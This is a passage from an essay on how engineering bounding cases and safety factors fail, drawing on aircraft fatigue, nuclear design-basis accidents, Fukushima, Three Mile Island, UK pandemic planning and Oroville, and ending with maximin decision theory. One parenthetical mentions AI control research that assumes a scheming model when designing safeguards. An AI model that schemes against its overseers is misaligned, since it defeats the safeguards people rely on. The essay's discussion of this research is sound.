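A load of 7.33 g produces roughly twice the stress of the 3.5 g at which the wing came off in Nevada, so a crack less than a quarter as large will break the part. Cold makes steel less tough, and a 30 percent loss of toughness would reduce the critical crack size by about another half. An aircraft that survived the test could have only small cracks in the parts the test had stressed, and engineers could calculate how long the largest of those would take to become dangerous in flight. They repeated the test after about 1,500 hours, and later extended the interval to 3,000.

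The proof test protected better against unknown flaws than the assumed crack did, because nobody had to guess a flaw's size or know exactly where to look. But it was expensive and could destroy the part being tested.

By February 1972 the Air Force had tested 340 F-111s. According to Lincoln, 11 major failures occurred over the whole programme, all from defects that could have destroyed an aircraft in flight. He adds that each aircraft would have failed in service sooner than the fatigue test had indicated, and concludes that the safe-life method was invalid for these steels.

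That conclusion is sound, but the 11 failures need not all have come from freak flaws like the one in Nevada. If the shape number was 3, a factor of four left each aircraft with a 1 in 65 chance of failing early, which implies about five early failures among the 340 aircraft and nine among all 563. Much of the total could be due to a factor that was too small for steel. The factor of 13 that Lincoln gives for such steel might have prevented many of these failures, though not one after 100 hours. It would also have cut the safe life from 6,000 hours to about 1,850.

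The Air Force could easily have kept the old rule. It could not reproduce the Nevada failure in a laboratory, and no other F-111 failed in flight in the same way. Lincoln thinks the Air Force would probably have dismissed the flaw as one of a kind if other aircraft hadn't had similar trouble. The Northrop F-5, for example, passed a 16,000-hour test, but one aircraft failed after 1,900 hours because a tool had left a mark in a highly stressed part of the wing.

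Tiffany and colleagues report that losses from structural failure fell greatly after the Air Force applied damage tolerance to its whole fleet, including older types. Fatigue still caused 44 percent of the 37 noncombat losses after 1972 that the Air Force attributed to structural failure.

### Many small cracks

In the late 1970s, engineers took apart the wing of a C-5A transport that had been in service and inspected 44,641 fastener holes. According to the National Research Council's *Aging of U.S. Air Force Aircraft* (1997), none of the original manufacturing damage was as large as the assumed crack, but there were 1,361 small cracks, more than anyone had expected.

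The number mattered most in aircraft that relied on spare members. After fatigue destroyed two Comet airliners in 1954, designers of large aircraft adopted fail-safe construction. If one piece of a wing broke, the pieces around it would carry the load until somebody noticed the break. That works only while those pieces are in good condition. Engineers call it "widespread fatigue damage" when a structure has cracked in so many places that it can no longer survive the loss of one piece.

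The KC-135 tanker reached that stage early. In 1962 a test wing lasted 55,080 hours, and the Air Force expected 13,000 hours of service after some modifications. But the lower wing skins were made of a brittle alloy and carried about 50 percent more stress than those of the related Boeing 707. Lincoln counts 14 cases of sudden cracking in aircraft with 1,800 to 5,000 hours, and about 30 in all by 17,000 hours. The longest crack was 1.1 metres. The wings held each time because the neighbouring panels took the load.

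The 1962 laboratory test made the wing look more durable than it was. Every 200 flights, it applied a load of 90 percent of the design limit, and such heavy loads slow later crack growth. A more realistic test in 1972 produced 1,060 cracks, compared with 367 in 1962. Lincoln says the wing in the 1972 test broke at 55,505 hours, though the National Research Council gives 43,200.

Engineers then dismantled six wings from service. They found 245 cracks at least 1.27 millimetres long, including 29 pairs in which one crack could break its panel and set off the other. Once a panel had failed, about 20 nearby holes came under much higher stress, and a one-millimetre crack at any of them would leave the wing considerably weaker than its design required. R. Meadows, an Air Force analyst, calculated that the fleet would lose between one and 14 aircraft by 13,000 hours. Wings with only 8,000 to 10,000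 hours later turned out to be in worse condition than his sample. The engineers recommended new lower skins at 8,000 to 9,000 hours, and the Air Force fitted them without losing an aircraft.

The dangerous crack was one millimetre, smaller than the assumed crack of 1.27 millimetres. A part that can survive the larger crack alone can also survive the smaller one, but this doesn't show what happens when the next panel has failed too. Separate checks missed the combination, as they did with the satellite that became unstable because of two small errors.

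An Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 suffered the same kind of damage on 28 April 1988. It was 19 years old and had made 89,680 landings, and air pressure had stretched the cabin on each flight. Glue was supposed to share the load with the rivets where the skin panels overlapped, but it had let in moisture and separated. The rivets then carried the load, and small cracks grew from many holes in the same row. During a climb the cracks joined up and about 5.5 metres of the upper cabin tore away, but the crew landed the aircraft.

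The 737 had metal straps meant to stop a long crack in the skin and limit the size of the hole through which air would escape. Wanhill and colleagues report that the straps had come unglued too. Tiffany and colleagues think the small cracks ahead of the long one mattered more. They cite tests in which cracks of about 0.5 to 1 millimetre in holes along the path of a long crack reduced a panel's remaining strength by 20 to 30 percent. If a panel with one long crack had 10 percent more strength than it needed, a 25 percent loss would leave it with about 83 percent of what it needed. Boeing had been asking airlines to inspect these joints since 1972, so better maintenance could have prevented the accident.

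Regulators responded by bringing back a limit on aircraft service life. Since 2011 the US Federal Aviation Administration has required makers of large transport aircraft to determine when widespread damage begins, using full-scale fatigue tests. Wanhill and colleagues describe the resulting limit as effectively a safe life.

### What the assumed crack leaves to estimate

Damage tolerance still depends on statistics about inspectors. Lincoln explains that engineers count on an inspection to find cracks of a size that inspectors detect 90 percent of the time, with 95 percent confidence. Inspectors could demonstrate this by finding 29 out of 29 test cracks, because a team with exactly a 90 percent chance of finding each one would find them all less than 5 percent of the time. Inspectors who pass this test may still miss one crack in ten. Two inspections would miss only one in a hundred if the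 misses were independent, but the F-111's flaw shows why they may not be. Tiffany and colleagues also worry that people who look for rare flaws for years without finding any will become complacent. Lincoln thinks inspectors are considerably more likely to miss a serious crack than a factory is to leave one bigger than the rule assumes.

The requirement for two lifetimes or two inspection intervals is still a safety factor. It allows for errors in predicted crack growth, such as those caused by heavier loads than expected, but it can be too small. The F-15 fighter gained weight and flew harder missions than its designers had planned, and the National Research Council reports that this cut the time an initial flaw would take to reach a critical size to about a quarter of what it had been. The Air Force noticed because it was recording the loads on individual aircraft, and it ordered another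 full-scale test.

Engineers must also know where to assume the crack. In 1977 a Boeing 707 freighter belonging to Dan Air lost its right tailplane just before landing at Lusaka. The designers had expected any fatigue to occur in the lugs that attached the tailplane, so inspectors concentrated on those. The crack started at a fastener hole in the main spar instead. The tailplane was supposed to be fail-safe, but after the top of the spar broke, the rest didn't last long enough for anyone to discover the damage.

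The Air Force has since come to prefer fail-safe design, in which the engineer makes the more drastic assumption that a whole member has broken. The remaining structure must then carry the greatest load expected in service until somebody repairs the break. *Revised Damage Tolerance Requirements and Determination of Fail-Safety Life Limits* (2011) describes this as the only approach that protects against every kind of damage, including corrosion, bird strikes and fragments from a burst engine. The 1974 standard had allowed it but demanded much the same crack-growth analysis as for a structure with no spare members, so manufacturers had little reason to choose it. By 2011 no aircraft had been certified to the standard's fail-safe requirements.

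## How bounding cases fail

The Air Force's assumed crack could fail to protect an aircraft if a real crack was deeper, as the F-111's was, or started where nobody was looking, as in the Dan Air tailplane. Any bounding case has both weaknesses. A bounding case is a severe scenario that designers assume is at least as demanding as every other scenario that matters. An event can exceed the case by being a bigger version of what the designers expected, or bypass it by looking milder but doing harm in some other way. Nuclear power has a long record of both, because American regulators built reactor safety around a bounding case.

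### The maximum credible accident

At first the regulators relied on distance. In 1950 safety advisers to the Atomic Energy Commission proposed keeping the public away from any reactor by

distance in miles = 0.01 × √(power in kilowatts).

Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, calculates a required distance of five miles for a 250-megawatt reactor at Hanford, the government's plutonium production site in Washington State. A large modern reactor produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat and would need more than 17 miles. The formula came from modelling a huge release of radioactivity, with no need to specify the cause, from a reactor without containment, the sealed shell that now surrounds most reactors.

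Power companies, however, needed to build near the cities that would buy their electricity. *Making the accident hypothetical* (Goumri, 2022) describes how the advisers sidestepped their own distance formula in the mid-1950s for plants at Shippingport and Indian Point, on the grounds that the containment would hold. From then on, the safe distance depended on which accident the containment had to withstand. Each applicant calculated the radiation dose from its own "maximum credible accident", and according to the NRC, the releases they assumed varied widely.

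In 1961 the Atomic Energy Commission issued common guidelines that limited a person's radiation exposure in the maximum credible accident. The limits were 25 rem over the whole body, roughly 80 years' worth of natural background radiation, and 300 rem to the thyroid. Any lesser accident had to stay within the same limits.

The maximum credible accident always excluded some worse accidents that people could imagine. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that a sudden loss of cooling water could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of damage if the emergency cooling and the containment also failed (Wellock, 2021, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*). Regulators left that accident out because they did not find it credible. They judged credibility by counting faults, according to Goumri, who draws on the physicist and adviser David Okrent. An accident was generally credible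 if a single equipment failure or human error could cause it, and some people suggested treating it as incredible if it needed more than three or four independent faults at once.

Clifford Beck, who led the work on the guidelines, told a congress in Rome in 1959 that it was "inherently impossible to give an objective definition" of a credible accident, and that nobody could be sure of having examined every potential one. The concept remained in use under the name "design-basis accident". Bartel gives the example of losing outside electrical power, which designers had to plan for, and of a meteor strike, which they did not.

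The bounding case soon had to change. In 1966 experts realised that the molten core of a large new reactor might burn through the containment. Until then, according to Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, they had counted on the containment "in every case". Some advisers wanted stronger containments of a different design, but a task force endorsed the industry's preferred solution of making the emergency cooling so reliable that a meltdown would no longer be credible. The accident that a reactor had to be designed to withstand therefore depended on how well the designers expected one of their own systems to work.

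### Farmer's objection

F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear safety expert, criticized this way of thinking in 1967. He argued that no logical line separates credible accidents from incredible ones, and that an "incredible" accident is often a combination of ordinary events.

Counting faults can put accidents in the wrong order of likelihood. Suppose one accident needs two independent faults, each with a chance of 1 in 10,000, and another needs five, each with a chance of 1 in 10. The first accident has a chance of 1 in 100 million and the second 1 in 100,000. The second is a thousand times more likely, but the test would rule it out and treat the first as credible.

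Farmer proposed that designers estimate the probability and consequences of each accident in a spectrum from small to large. He drew a line on a graph of frequency against the amount of radioactive iodine released, and a reactor was acceptable if its accidents fell below the line. The line allowed an accident ten times as large only about a thirtieth as often. A limit based only on the average release would have allowed it a tenth as often, but Farmer thought the public minded one large accident more than many small ones.

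This method still required someone to choose the line, and it required believable probabilities, which were scarce. Stephen Hanauer, an adviser at the Atomic Energy Commission, objected that probability analysis did not give adequate assurance that analysts had considered every failure mode. Estimates also varied enormously. Wellock describes a dispute about the chance that a reactor would fail to shut down when something went wrong. General Electric put it at less than 1 in 400 trillion. The commission's staff used 1 in 1,000 for the failure of the shutdown system, and one consultant called that figure reasonable and General Electric's entirely unreasonable. A shared manufacturing defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a reactor in West Germany.

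Manufacturers had a practical reason to prefer a fixed list of accidents. When French officials proposed in 1975 to study accidents beyond the design basis, the reactor builder Framatome replied that the rules had to be set at the start. Otherwise, any accident that somebody studied might become one that the plant had to survive. This was a reasonable concern for a company that had to finish a design, but leaving an accident off the list doesn't make it less likely.

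Farmer's criticism of the boundary seems right, even though the replacement he proposed was hard to use. A design basis is a choice of the worst conditions a plant must withstand, so designers also need to know what happens when conditions are slightly worse. Two Japanese plants, both owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), have since provided an unusually clear comparison.

### Kashiwazaki-Kariwa and Fukushima

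On 16 July 2007 a magnitude 6.6 earthquake struck near Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, a seven-reactor plant on Japan's west coast. The offshore fault was longer than TEPCO had assumed when it designed the plant. On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off the east coast sent a tsunami into Fukushima Daiichi. The table gives the shaking at the base of the reactor buildings in gals (980 gals is the acceleration of gravity) and the height of the tsunami above the plant's reference sea level.

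| Plant and hazard | Design value | Actual value | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa unit 1, shaking | 273 gal | 680 gal | 2.5 |
| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa unit 2, shaking | 167 gal | 606 gal | 3.6 |
| Fukushima Daiichi unit 2, shaking | 438 gal | 550 gal | 1.3 |
| Fukushima Daiichi, tsunami | 6.1 m | 14–15 m | 2.3–2.5 |

The shaking at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa's unit 1 and the tsunami at Fukushima exceeded their design values by almost the same ratio. At Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, every reactor that was running or starting up shut down automatically and stayed cool. A transformer burned for about two hours, and a small amount of slightly radioactive water reached the sea. At Fukushima, three reactor cores melted and more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes.

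Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visited Kashiwazaki-Kariwa within weeks and found no significant visible damage to its safety equipment. They thought cautious choices at several stages of the design had probably made up for the underestimated earthquake. For example, Japanese rules required the most important structures to resist a steady sideways force three times that required for an ordinary building, whatever the earthquake calculation showed. The walls were therefore much stronger than needed for 273 gals.

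That spare strength helped for the same reason it did in the Brooklyn Bridge's cables. More shaking meant more force on the same walls and pipes, and slightly overloaded steel usually bends before it breaks. The transformer and the fire mains had less spare strength, and broken mains hampered the firefighters. The plant also kept its outside power, so its cooling pumps could keep running.

The ground around Fukushima's reactors 1 to 4 was 10 metres above the reference level. A tsunami of 9.9 metres would have flooded the seawater pumps on the shore, which would have been serious, but the reactor and turbine buildings would have stayed dry. A slightly higher one could enter through doors and air vents and reach the basements, which held most of the emergency generators and the switchgear that distributed their power. The plant therefore had a cliff edge at 10 metres, where a small increase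 in the tsunami's height could cause far more damage.

The earthquake had cut off outside power, and the emergency generators had started as planned. When the largest wave arrived about 50 minutes later, it disabled nearly all of them. Two air-cooled generators serving units 2 and 4 stood above the flood and still worked, but water had ruined the switchgear that connected them to the reactors. The plant had the duplicate equipment that the single-failure criterion requires, but the flood disabled nearly all of it at once. A third air-cooled generator, at unit 6, and its connections survived, and operators used it to cool units 5 and 6.

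A safety factor on the tsunami height could have kept the site dry, but only if it had been unusually large. A factor of 1.5 would have raised 6.1 metres to about 9.2, still below ground level, and the site needed a factor of about 2.5. The Onagawa plant, further north, had that kind of margin. Early estimates put the highest tsunami there at about 3 metres, but its owner built at 14.8. In 2011 the coast sank by a metre and the water reached about 13 metres, so the site stayed dry with roughly 80 centimetres to spare. Onagawa also had a cliff edge, but the margin meant that it took a higher tsunami to reach it.

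The earthquake's shaking also exceeded the design basis at three of Fukushima's reactors, by up to about a quarter. The International Atomic Energy Agency found no sign that the shaking had disabled the main safety equipment, although a Japanese parliamentary investigation thought it might have caused a small leak in unit 1. If the agency is right, the plant had enough spare strength to withstand more shaking than it was designed for, but very little protection against a tsunami higher than its design basis.

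The danger of a tsunami was already known. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that a great earthquake off Fukushima could produce a wave of up to 15.7 metres at the site. The company doubted the assumption behind the figure and asked a committee of civil engineers to study it further. A better estimate was therefore available, but TEPCO could have taken cheaper precautions without accepting it. Watertight doors, or a generator and its switchgear on higher ground, would have limited the sudden jump in damage once a wave exceeded the plant's defences, whatever its height.

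TEPCO had taken some steps of this sort after 2007. It bought fire engines for Fukushima Daiichi and built an emergency centre there that could withstand an earthquake. Workers used both in 2011. The fire engines, which TEPCO had not bought with a tsunami in mind, pumped water into the reactors, but too late to prevent the meltdowns.

Regulators elsewhere drew a similar lesson. European governments ran "stress tests" in which plant owners had to assume earthquakes or floods increasingly larger than the design basis until they found the "cliff edge", the point where a slightly larger event would cause much worse damage. In 2012 the NRC ordered American plants to prepare for an external event of any size that cut off all normal and emergency alternating-current power and their usual source of cooling water. Plants bought portable pumps and generators and stored them where one event was unlikely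 to destroy them all. Because these preparations assume the loss of power and cooling water whatever the cause, they provide a backup if the bounding case turns out to be wrong.

### Rain without a known limit

Better science may not prevent bounds from being exceeded, because there may be no largest possible flood to find. The National Academies' 2024 review of "probable maximum precipitation" found no compelling case for a limit on rainfall, and the new definition it proposes applies only to the climate of a stated period.

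The climate period matters because warmer air can hold more water, about 7 percent more for each degree Celsius. If the heaviest storms strengthened at that rate, two degrees of warming would raise a 650-millimetre estimate to about 744 millimetres. A dam designed for the old figure would have a different chance of failure at the end of its life than at the beginning, even if the engineers made no mistake. The committee wants scientists to eventually estimate these depths from large sets of detailed climate simulations, which could contain far more extreme storms than the historical record does.

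Underestimating the largest storm matters most at earth dams, where water rising even slightly above the top can wash the dam away. No calculation of that storm can guarantee that water will never reach the top.

### What dominance requires

A bounding case fails when an earthquake, tsunami or storm exceeds it. It can also fail when the event is smaller than the one the designers prepared for, because a design that withstands the larger event does not always withstand every smaller one.

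In the earlier notation, *g*(*d*, *u*) measures how far conditions *u* exceed what a design *d* can bear. If *u*\* is the bounding case, dominance holds if

*g*(*d*, *u*) ≤ *g*(*d*, *u*\*)

for every other case *u* that matters. Most systems can fail in several ways, each with its own *g*, and the inequality then has to hold for all of them. The lift with a counterweight broke this rule, because an empty car pulled on the brake harder than a moderately full one. (Researchers who assume that an AI model is scheming often rely on dominance too, when they expect safeguards against a hostile model to work against a merely faulty one.)

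A river wall that holds back four metres of water will normally hold back three, so it is fairly safe to assume that the highest water level covers the lower ones. This kind of assumption becomes doubtful when people have ranked cases by a single measure, such as the size of a broken pipe or the number of deaths, but the response depends on several things.

A safety system powerful enough for the worst accident may still be too unreliable for milder accidents that happen more often. A reader who commented on *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history from the NRC, recalled applying Farmer's ideas to a British reactor in 1968. He had concluded that accidents less severe but more frequent than the maximum credible one determined how reliable most safety systems had to be. Suppose an emergency pump fails to start 1 time in 1,000, and the core will melt without it. If a huge pipe breaks once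 in 10,000 years, the break and a pump failure together cause a meltdown once in 10 million years. If a minor fault requires the same pump once in 10 years, the fault and a pump failure cause a meltdown once in 10,000 years.

### Three Mile Island

The standard bounding case for an American reactor was the sudden break of one of its largest cooling pipes, which are nearly a metre across. On 28 March 1979 the second reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, lost cooling water through a much smaller opening. The pumps that fed its steam generators stopped, pressure rose, and a relief valve opened as intended but then failed to close. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.

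Emergency pumps automatically began to replace the lost water. The operators saw a high water level in one part of the system, thought the whole system was too full, and reduced the flow. Water kept escaping for more than two hours before somebody closed a second valve, and nearly half the core melted.

Large and small breaks in a reactor's pipes require different responses. When a huge pipe breaks, the pressure collapses within seconds, and pumps that move large volumes of water at low pressure can flood the core. This happens too fast for people to intervene, so designers make the response automatic. With a small leak, the pressure can stay too high for the low-pressure pumps to deliver any water. The reactor then depends on smaller high-pressure pumps for hours, which gives operators time to help or make things worse.

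The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (the Kemeny Commission) called the preoccupation with worst-case equipment failures a major flaw in the approach to nuclear safety. The commission considered it natural for regulators and industry to ask "What is the worst kind of equipment failure that can occur?" But people had focused on large breaks and believed that if they could control those, they need not worry about "less important" accidents. The commission wrote that combinations of minor failures were likely to happen much more often and deserved thorough study.

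The nuclear engineer Thomas Pigford, a member of the commission, agreed with most of the report but thought this criticism could mislead. He wrote in *Supplemental Views* that small-break accidents were known and that analysts had examined and predicted this type before 1979. He also rejected the idea that a fixation on large breaks had left the operators unprepared for the hydrogen that the overheated core produced, because analysis of a break of any size would predict hydrogen if somebody cut the cooling water as much as the operators did. He added that the containment had held and very little radioactivity had escaped.

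Good evidence supports Pigford's first point. In the 1960s General Electric had argued that the official accidents left out small mishaps that could become serious. The *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, led by the MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen, identified small leaks and operator error as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown. Goumri adds that the most likely routes to a meltdown in that study involved several failures at once, which regulators in the 1960s had classed as incredible. The failure mode was therefore already known in the profession.

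Even so, a published analysis does not help an operator who has never trained for the accident. Pigford wrote that the safety analyses had not allowed for poor training and procedures, or for the accident these could produce if the relief valve stuck open. He also thought that the operators' ability to defeat the safety systems had received too little attention. His account can be reconciled with the commission's, since engineers had calculated how a small leak would affect the reactor but had given too little thought to its effect on the people in the control room.

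An assumption can look pessimistic without being the worst case. Roger Mattson, a senior NRC official, told the commission that people had thought of the operator as "a force for good", so leaving the operator out of an analysis seemed conservative. If operators could only help, a reactor that was safe without them would be at least as safe with them. But at Three Mile Island, the emergency pumps would have kept the core covered if no one had interfered with them.

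The accident divided French officials. Goumri quotes the military division of France's atomic energy commission as saying that the accident "defeated the concept of a reference accident". The commission's head saw no deficiency in the country's safety philosophy. The military division probably went too far, since a reactor still has to survive a large break, but the accident showed that a reactor able to survive one isn't necessarily protected against other accidents.

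### Britain's influenza plan

Health planners made the same kind of assumption about pandemics. The British government assesses major emergencies with a "reasonable worst-case scenario", in which the word "reasonable" does much the same work as "credible" did for reactors. For years its main pandemic scenario was influenza. Half the population would fall ill and up to 2.5 percent of those would die, which for about 65.6 million people means

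65.6 million × 0.5 × 0.025 = 820,000 deaths.

By the end of 2023 the United Kingdom had recorded about 235,000 deaths involving Covid-19, less than a third of the planning figure. The comparison is not quite fair, because the planners assumed that nothing would slow the influenza, whereas lockdowns and vaccines prevented many Covid-19 deaths. But in March 2020 researchers at Imperial College London estimated that an unchecked Covid-19 epidemic would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain, which is still below the planning figure.

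The plan for 820,000 deaths was only partly useful. Officials adapted emergency legislation drafted for an influenza pandemic into the Coronavirus Act 2020. But the 2011 influenza strategy assumed that a new virus would spread too fast to contain and that trying to stop it would waste resources, so the country planned to treat the sick and manage the deaths. It had a large stockpile of antiviral drugs, which did nothing against a coronavirus, and very little capacity to trace and isolate contacts. In February 2020 the government's scientific advisers recorded that Public Health England could cope with about five new cases a week.

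The influenza scenario assumed more deaths than Covid-19 caused, but it required almost no large-scale contact tracing. Planning for an influenza twice as deadly would have led to more drugs and mortuary space, but not to a tracing system.

Besides the scenario that had roughly the right scale but the wrong disease, the 2019 national risk assessment included a separate one for a new infectious disease like SARS or MERS, both caused by coronaviruses. That disease was similar to the one that arrived, but the scenario envisaged only about 2,000 cases and 200 deaths, a tiny fraction of the actual scale.

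The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, published in July 2024, found that the United Kingdom had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The country had long planned for influenza, but that planning was inadequate for the global pandemic that arrived. The Inquiry criticised the reliance on a single scenario and the focus on coping with a disease rather than preventing its spread. It recommended that the governments of the United Kingdom move away from single reasonable worst-case scenarios, assess a wider range of scenarios for each kind of risk, consider prevention as well as response, and examine how several risks might combine.

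The government had already changed part of its approach in its 2023 public risk register, which replaced influenza with a respiratory pandemic caused by an unspecified pathogen and raised the figure to 840,000 deaths. Leaving the pathogen open is an improvement because it discourages planners from relying on one drug. But the register still used a single scenario of an unchecked respiratory disease, with a death toll calculated from the same two percentages. In its formal response to the Inquiry in January 2025, the government said that its risk assessments now used several scenarios where a single one was not enough, and that its pandemic plans would cover different routes of transmission. In autumn 2025 it ran Exercise Pegasus, a national rehearsal for a pandemic caused by an imaginary enterovirus, from the family that includes polio.

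Adding scenarios may not solve the problem, because a longer list can still leave something out, and each addition takes money and attention. Additional scenarios help most if they require different responses. Five respiratory viruses with different death rates would mainly test hospital capacity five times. A slow disease that spreads before symptoms appear, one that mostly harms children and one carried by insects would each require measures that the others do not.

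### The Oroville spillway

The main spillway of Oroville Dam, in northern California, is a concrete chute that carries water from the reservoir down to the river. Engineers designed it for controlled releases of 150,000 cubic feet per second, and for nearly 300,000 in the most extreme flood. On 7 February 2017, part of the chute's floor broke up at a flow of about 52,500 cubic feet per second, less than a fifth of that maximum.

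Operators cut the flow down the broken main chute to limit the damage, and heavy rain then filled the reservoir. On 11 February water ran over the emergency spillway for the first time since the dam was finished in 1968. The spillway, a concrete wall at the top of a bare hillside, had a nominal capacity of roughly 350,000 cubic feet per second. The flow peaked at about 12,600, under 4 percent of capacity, but it cut into the hillside so quickly that officials feared the wall would collapse. They ordered about 188,000 people to leave and sent 100,000 cubic feet per second down the main chute to lower the lake. The dam held, and the emergency and repairs cost about $1.1 billion.

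An independent team of engineers concluded in a January 2018 report that fast-moving water had most likely entered cracks and joints in the chute and pushed a section of the floor up from below. The floor was thin above its drains, its anchors were weak, and it rested in places on badly weathered rock. Once one section lifted, the water tore out the rest and dug into the ground underneath.

The upward push depends mainly on the water's speed, and its speed depends more on how far it has fallen than on how much of it there is. Ignoring friction, water that has dropped 30 metres moves at

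√(2 × 9.8 × 30) ≈ 24 metres per second,

whether the chute is nearly full or nearly empty. If a raised edge at a joint stops that water and turns it downwards, it can create a pressure of up to about 290 kilopascals. A concrete slab 0.4 metres thick presses down with only about 9. Even a small part of the water's pressure, spread under the slab, could therefore lift it if the anchors and drains didn't do their job. A flow six times as large would be a much harder test of whether the chute could carry the water, but it might be only a slightly harder test of whether the floor would stay down.

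In the floods of January 1997, the chute carried about 160,000 cubic feet per second, three times the flow at which it failed 20 years later. Surviving a larger flow shows that a structure can survive a smaller one only if its condition hasn't changed. By 2017, cracks had opened, repairs had aged and the anchors had probably weakened, so the earlier success was poor evidence that the chute could carry a smaller flow.

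Three environmental groups had foreseen the trouble at the emergency spillway. In 2005 they asked federal regulators to require a concrete surface on the hillside below it, because they expected erosion during a flood. State and federal officials judged the existing arrangement adequate. Their figure for how much water could pass over the wall did not account for what the water would do to the hillside.

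The investigators described a long-term failure by the dam's owner, its regulators and the wider profession to recognise weaknesses that had existed since construction, and did not blame any single engineer or organisation. Inspectors had visited regularly and seen cracks in the chute, which people had come to regard as normal. The investigators thought such visits were necessary but could not replace a thorough review of the original design and geology. Construction records already described the poor rock beneath the chute.

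## Is it reasonable to design for the worst case?

The engineers at Oroville prepared for the wrong worst case. Even when engineers identify the worst case correctly, preparing for it can be a mistake if it costs too much. Decision theorists have argued since the 1940s about when a choice should depend only on the worst outcome. Under their best-known rule, maximin, a person chooses the option whose worst outcome is best.

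Suppose a power company has to choose a sea wall for a plant. Its engineers estimate a 94 percent chance of no flood during the plant's life, a 5 percent chance of a 5-metre flood and a 1 percent chance of a 12-metre flood. The table gives the cost of each choice in millions of dollars, including flood damage.

| Option | No flood | 5-metre flood | 12-metre flood | Worst cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
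| No wall | 0 | 400 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 30 |
| Low wall | 10 | 10 | 1,010 | 1,010 | 20 |
| High wall | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A company that follows maximin builds the high wall, because the high wall's worst cost is only 100. If the company goes by expected value instead, it multiplies each cost by its probability, adds the results for each option, and chooses the lowest total. It then builds the low wall, which has an expected cost of (0.99 × 10) + (0.01 × 1,010) = 20.

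### Harsanyi's objection

Probabilities play no part in maximin. If the chance of a 12-metre flood fell to one in a billion, the first company would still have to build the high wall.

The economist Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, thought it irrational to follow maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He was replying to the philosopher John Rawls, who had argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that people who didn't know their own place in society would use maximin to choose its rules. Harsanyi imagines someone in New York with two job offers, a dull and badly paid one nearby and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight the next day. The worst outcome of staying is a poor job, and the worst outcome of going is death in a plane crash. Under maximin the person must stay, however safe the flight and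 however good the job, and by the same reasoning nobody could ever cross a street, because a car might hit them.

Harsanyi also argued that people cannot avoid probabilities by refusing to state them. Suppose you can choose between a bet that pays $100 if a candidate wins an election and one that pays $100 if the candidate loses. If you choose the first, you are acting as if the candidate has at least an even chance of winning. Harsanyi concluded that people who follow maximin act as if the worst outcome were certain, or nearly so.

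A single decision doesn't reveal that much. The high wall costs $90 million more than the low one and prevents $1 billion of damage in a 12-metre flood, so on average it is worth building if the flood is at least 9 percent likely. But a company that follows maximin would build the high wall even if it cost $990 million, which makes sense on average only if the flood is more than 98 percent likely. Harsanyi is therefore right about anyone who follows the rule at any price. (Near certainty can be a fair assumption if an opponent is choosing the outcome, as in the first of Shlegeris's reasons for worst-case thinking, but the sea isn't an opponent.)

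*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* identifies two grounds for pessimism that don't require going so far. The first is that nobody can give a precise probability, so a cautious person plans for the worst plausible probability distribution. If the chance of a 12-metre flood was somewhere between 1 and 10 percent, the engineers would use 10 percent. The low wall would then cost $110 million on average, more than the high wall. The second is that people may reasonably give extra weight to bad outcomes, for example by treating a 1 percent chance of disaster like a 10 percent chance. On either ground, the company could still decide against the high wall if the flood became unlikely enough.

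### Rawls's conditions

Rawls did not recommend maximin for everyday decisions. He thought it was reasonable in unusual situations with three features:

- There is good reason to distrust any estimate of the probabilities.
- The person cares little about gaining more than the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that the person could hardly accept.

Harsanyi's traveller can look up how often planes crash and cares a great deal about the better job, so Rawls could agree that the traveller should fly.

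Some algebra explains why the features belong together. Suppose a cautious option has a guaranteed result. A riskier option turns out better by an amount *G* if all goes well, and worse by an amount *L* if there is a disaster. On average, the cautious option is better when the chance of disaster is above

*G* ÷ (*G* + *L*).

In the choice between the high wall and the low one, *G* is 90 and *L* is 910, which gives the same 9 percent as before. If a generator on higher ground cost $1 million and would prevent a loss of $1 billion, *G* would be 1 and *L* 999, and the threshold would be 1 in 1,000. When there is little to gain and a great deal to lose, the threshold is very low, and people can choose the cautious option without knowing the probability, as long as they are confident it is above the threshold.

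Harsanyi conceded that maximin sometimes gives reasonable answers, but only when the same choice is also best, or nearly best, by expected value. The algebra supports this claim. But a designer who can't estimate a probability may still be able to judge whether Rawls's conditions hold, so the conditions are useful even if Harsanyi is right about why they work.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner built on these conditions in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). The precautionary principle is the idea that society should guard against serious harm before science has proved that the danger exists. Gardiner defended a limited version, in which people act on the worst case only when Rawls's conditions hold, and he thought climate change was a plausible example. He also required the outcomes considered to be realistic, because otherwise anyone could justify any precaution by inventing a large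 enough disaster. But a realistic outcome is presumably one whose probability isn't negligible, so the planner still needs a rough idea of likelihood. "Realistic" is also about as hard to define as "credible" was for reactor accidents.

*There is no core to precaution* (2009) replies that no single decision rule captures what people mean by precaution. It describes several practices from navigation that together match people's intuitions better than Gardiner's principle does. The criticism of the word "core" is fair, but a rule can be sound for some decisions without covering every kind of caution.

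### A system with unknown failure modes

Unknown failure modes easily meet Rawls's condition about probabilities, because nobody can reliably estimate the chance of a failure that nobody has identified. Whether the other conditions are met depends on the precaution.

The lifeboats on Hansson's supposedly unsinkable ship cost more than a billion dollars per expected life saved only because the calculated chance of sinking was so low. If the true chance is a thousand times higher, the cost falls to just over a million dollars per expected life saved. The boats are also a small part of the price of a ship, and without them everyone on board would drown if it sank, so Rawls's conditions favour fitting them. They would not favour making the hull so thick that the ship could carry no cargo, because the owner would give up far too much. The condition about small gains therefore gives at least a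 rough rule for when to stop adding protection.

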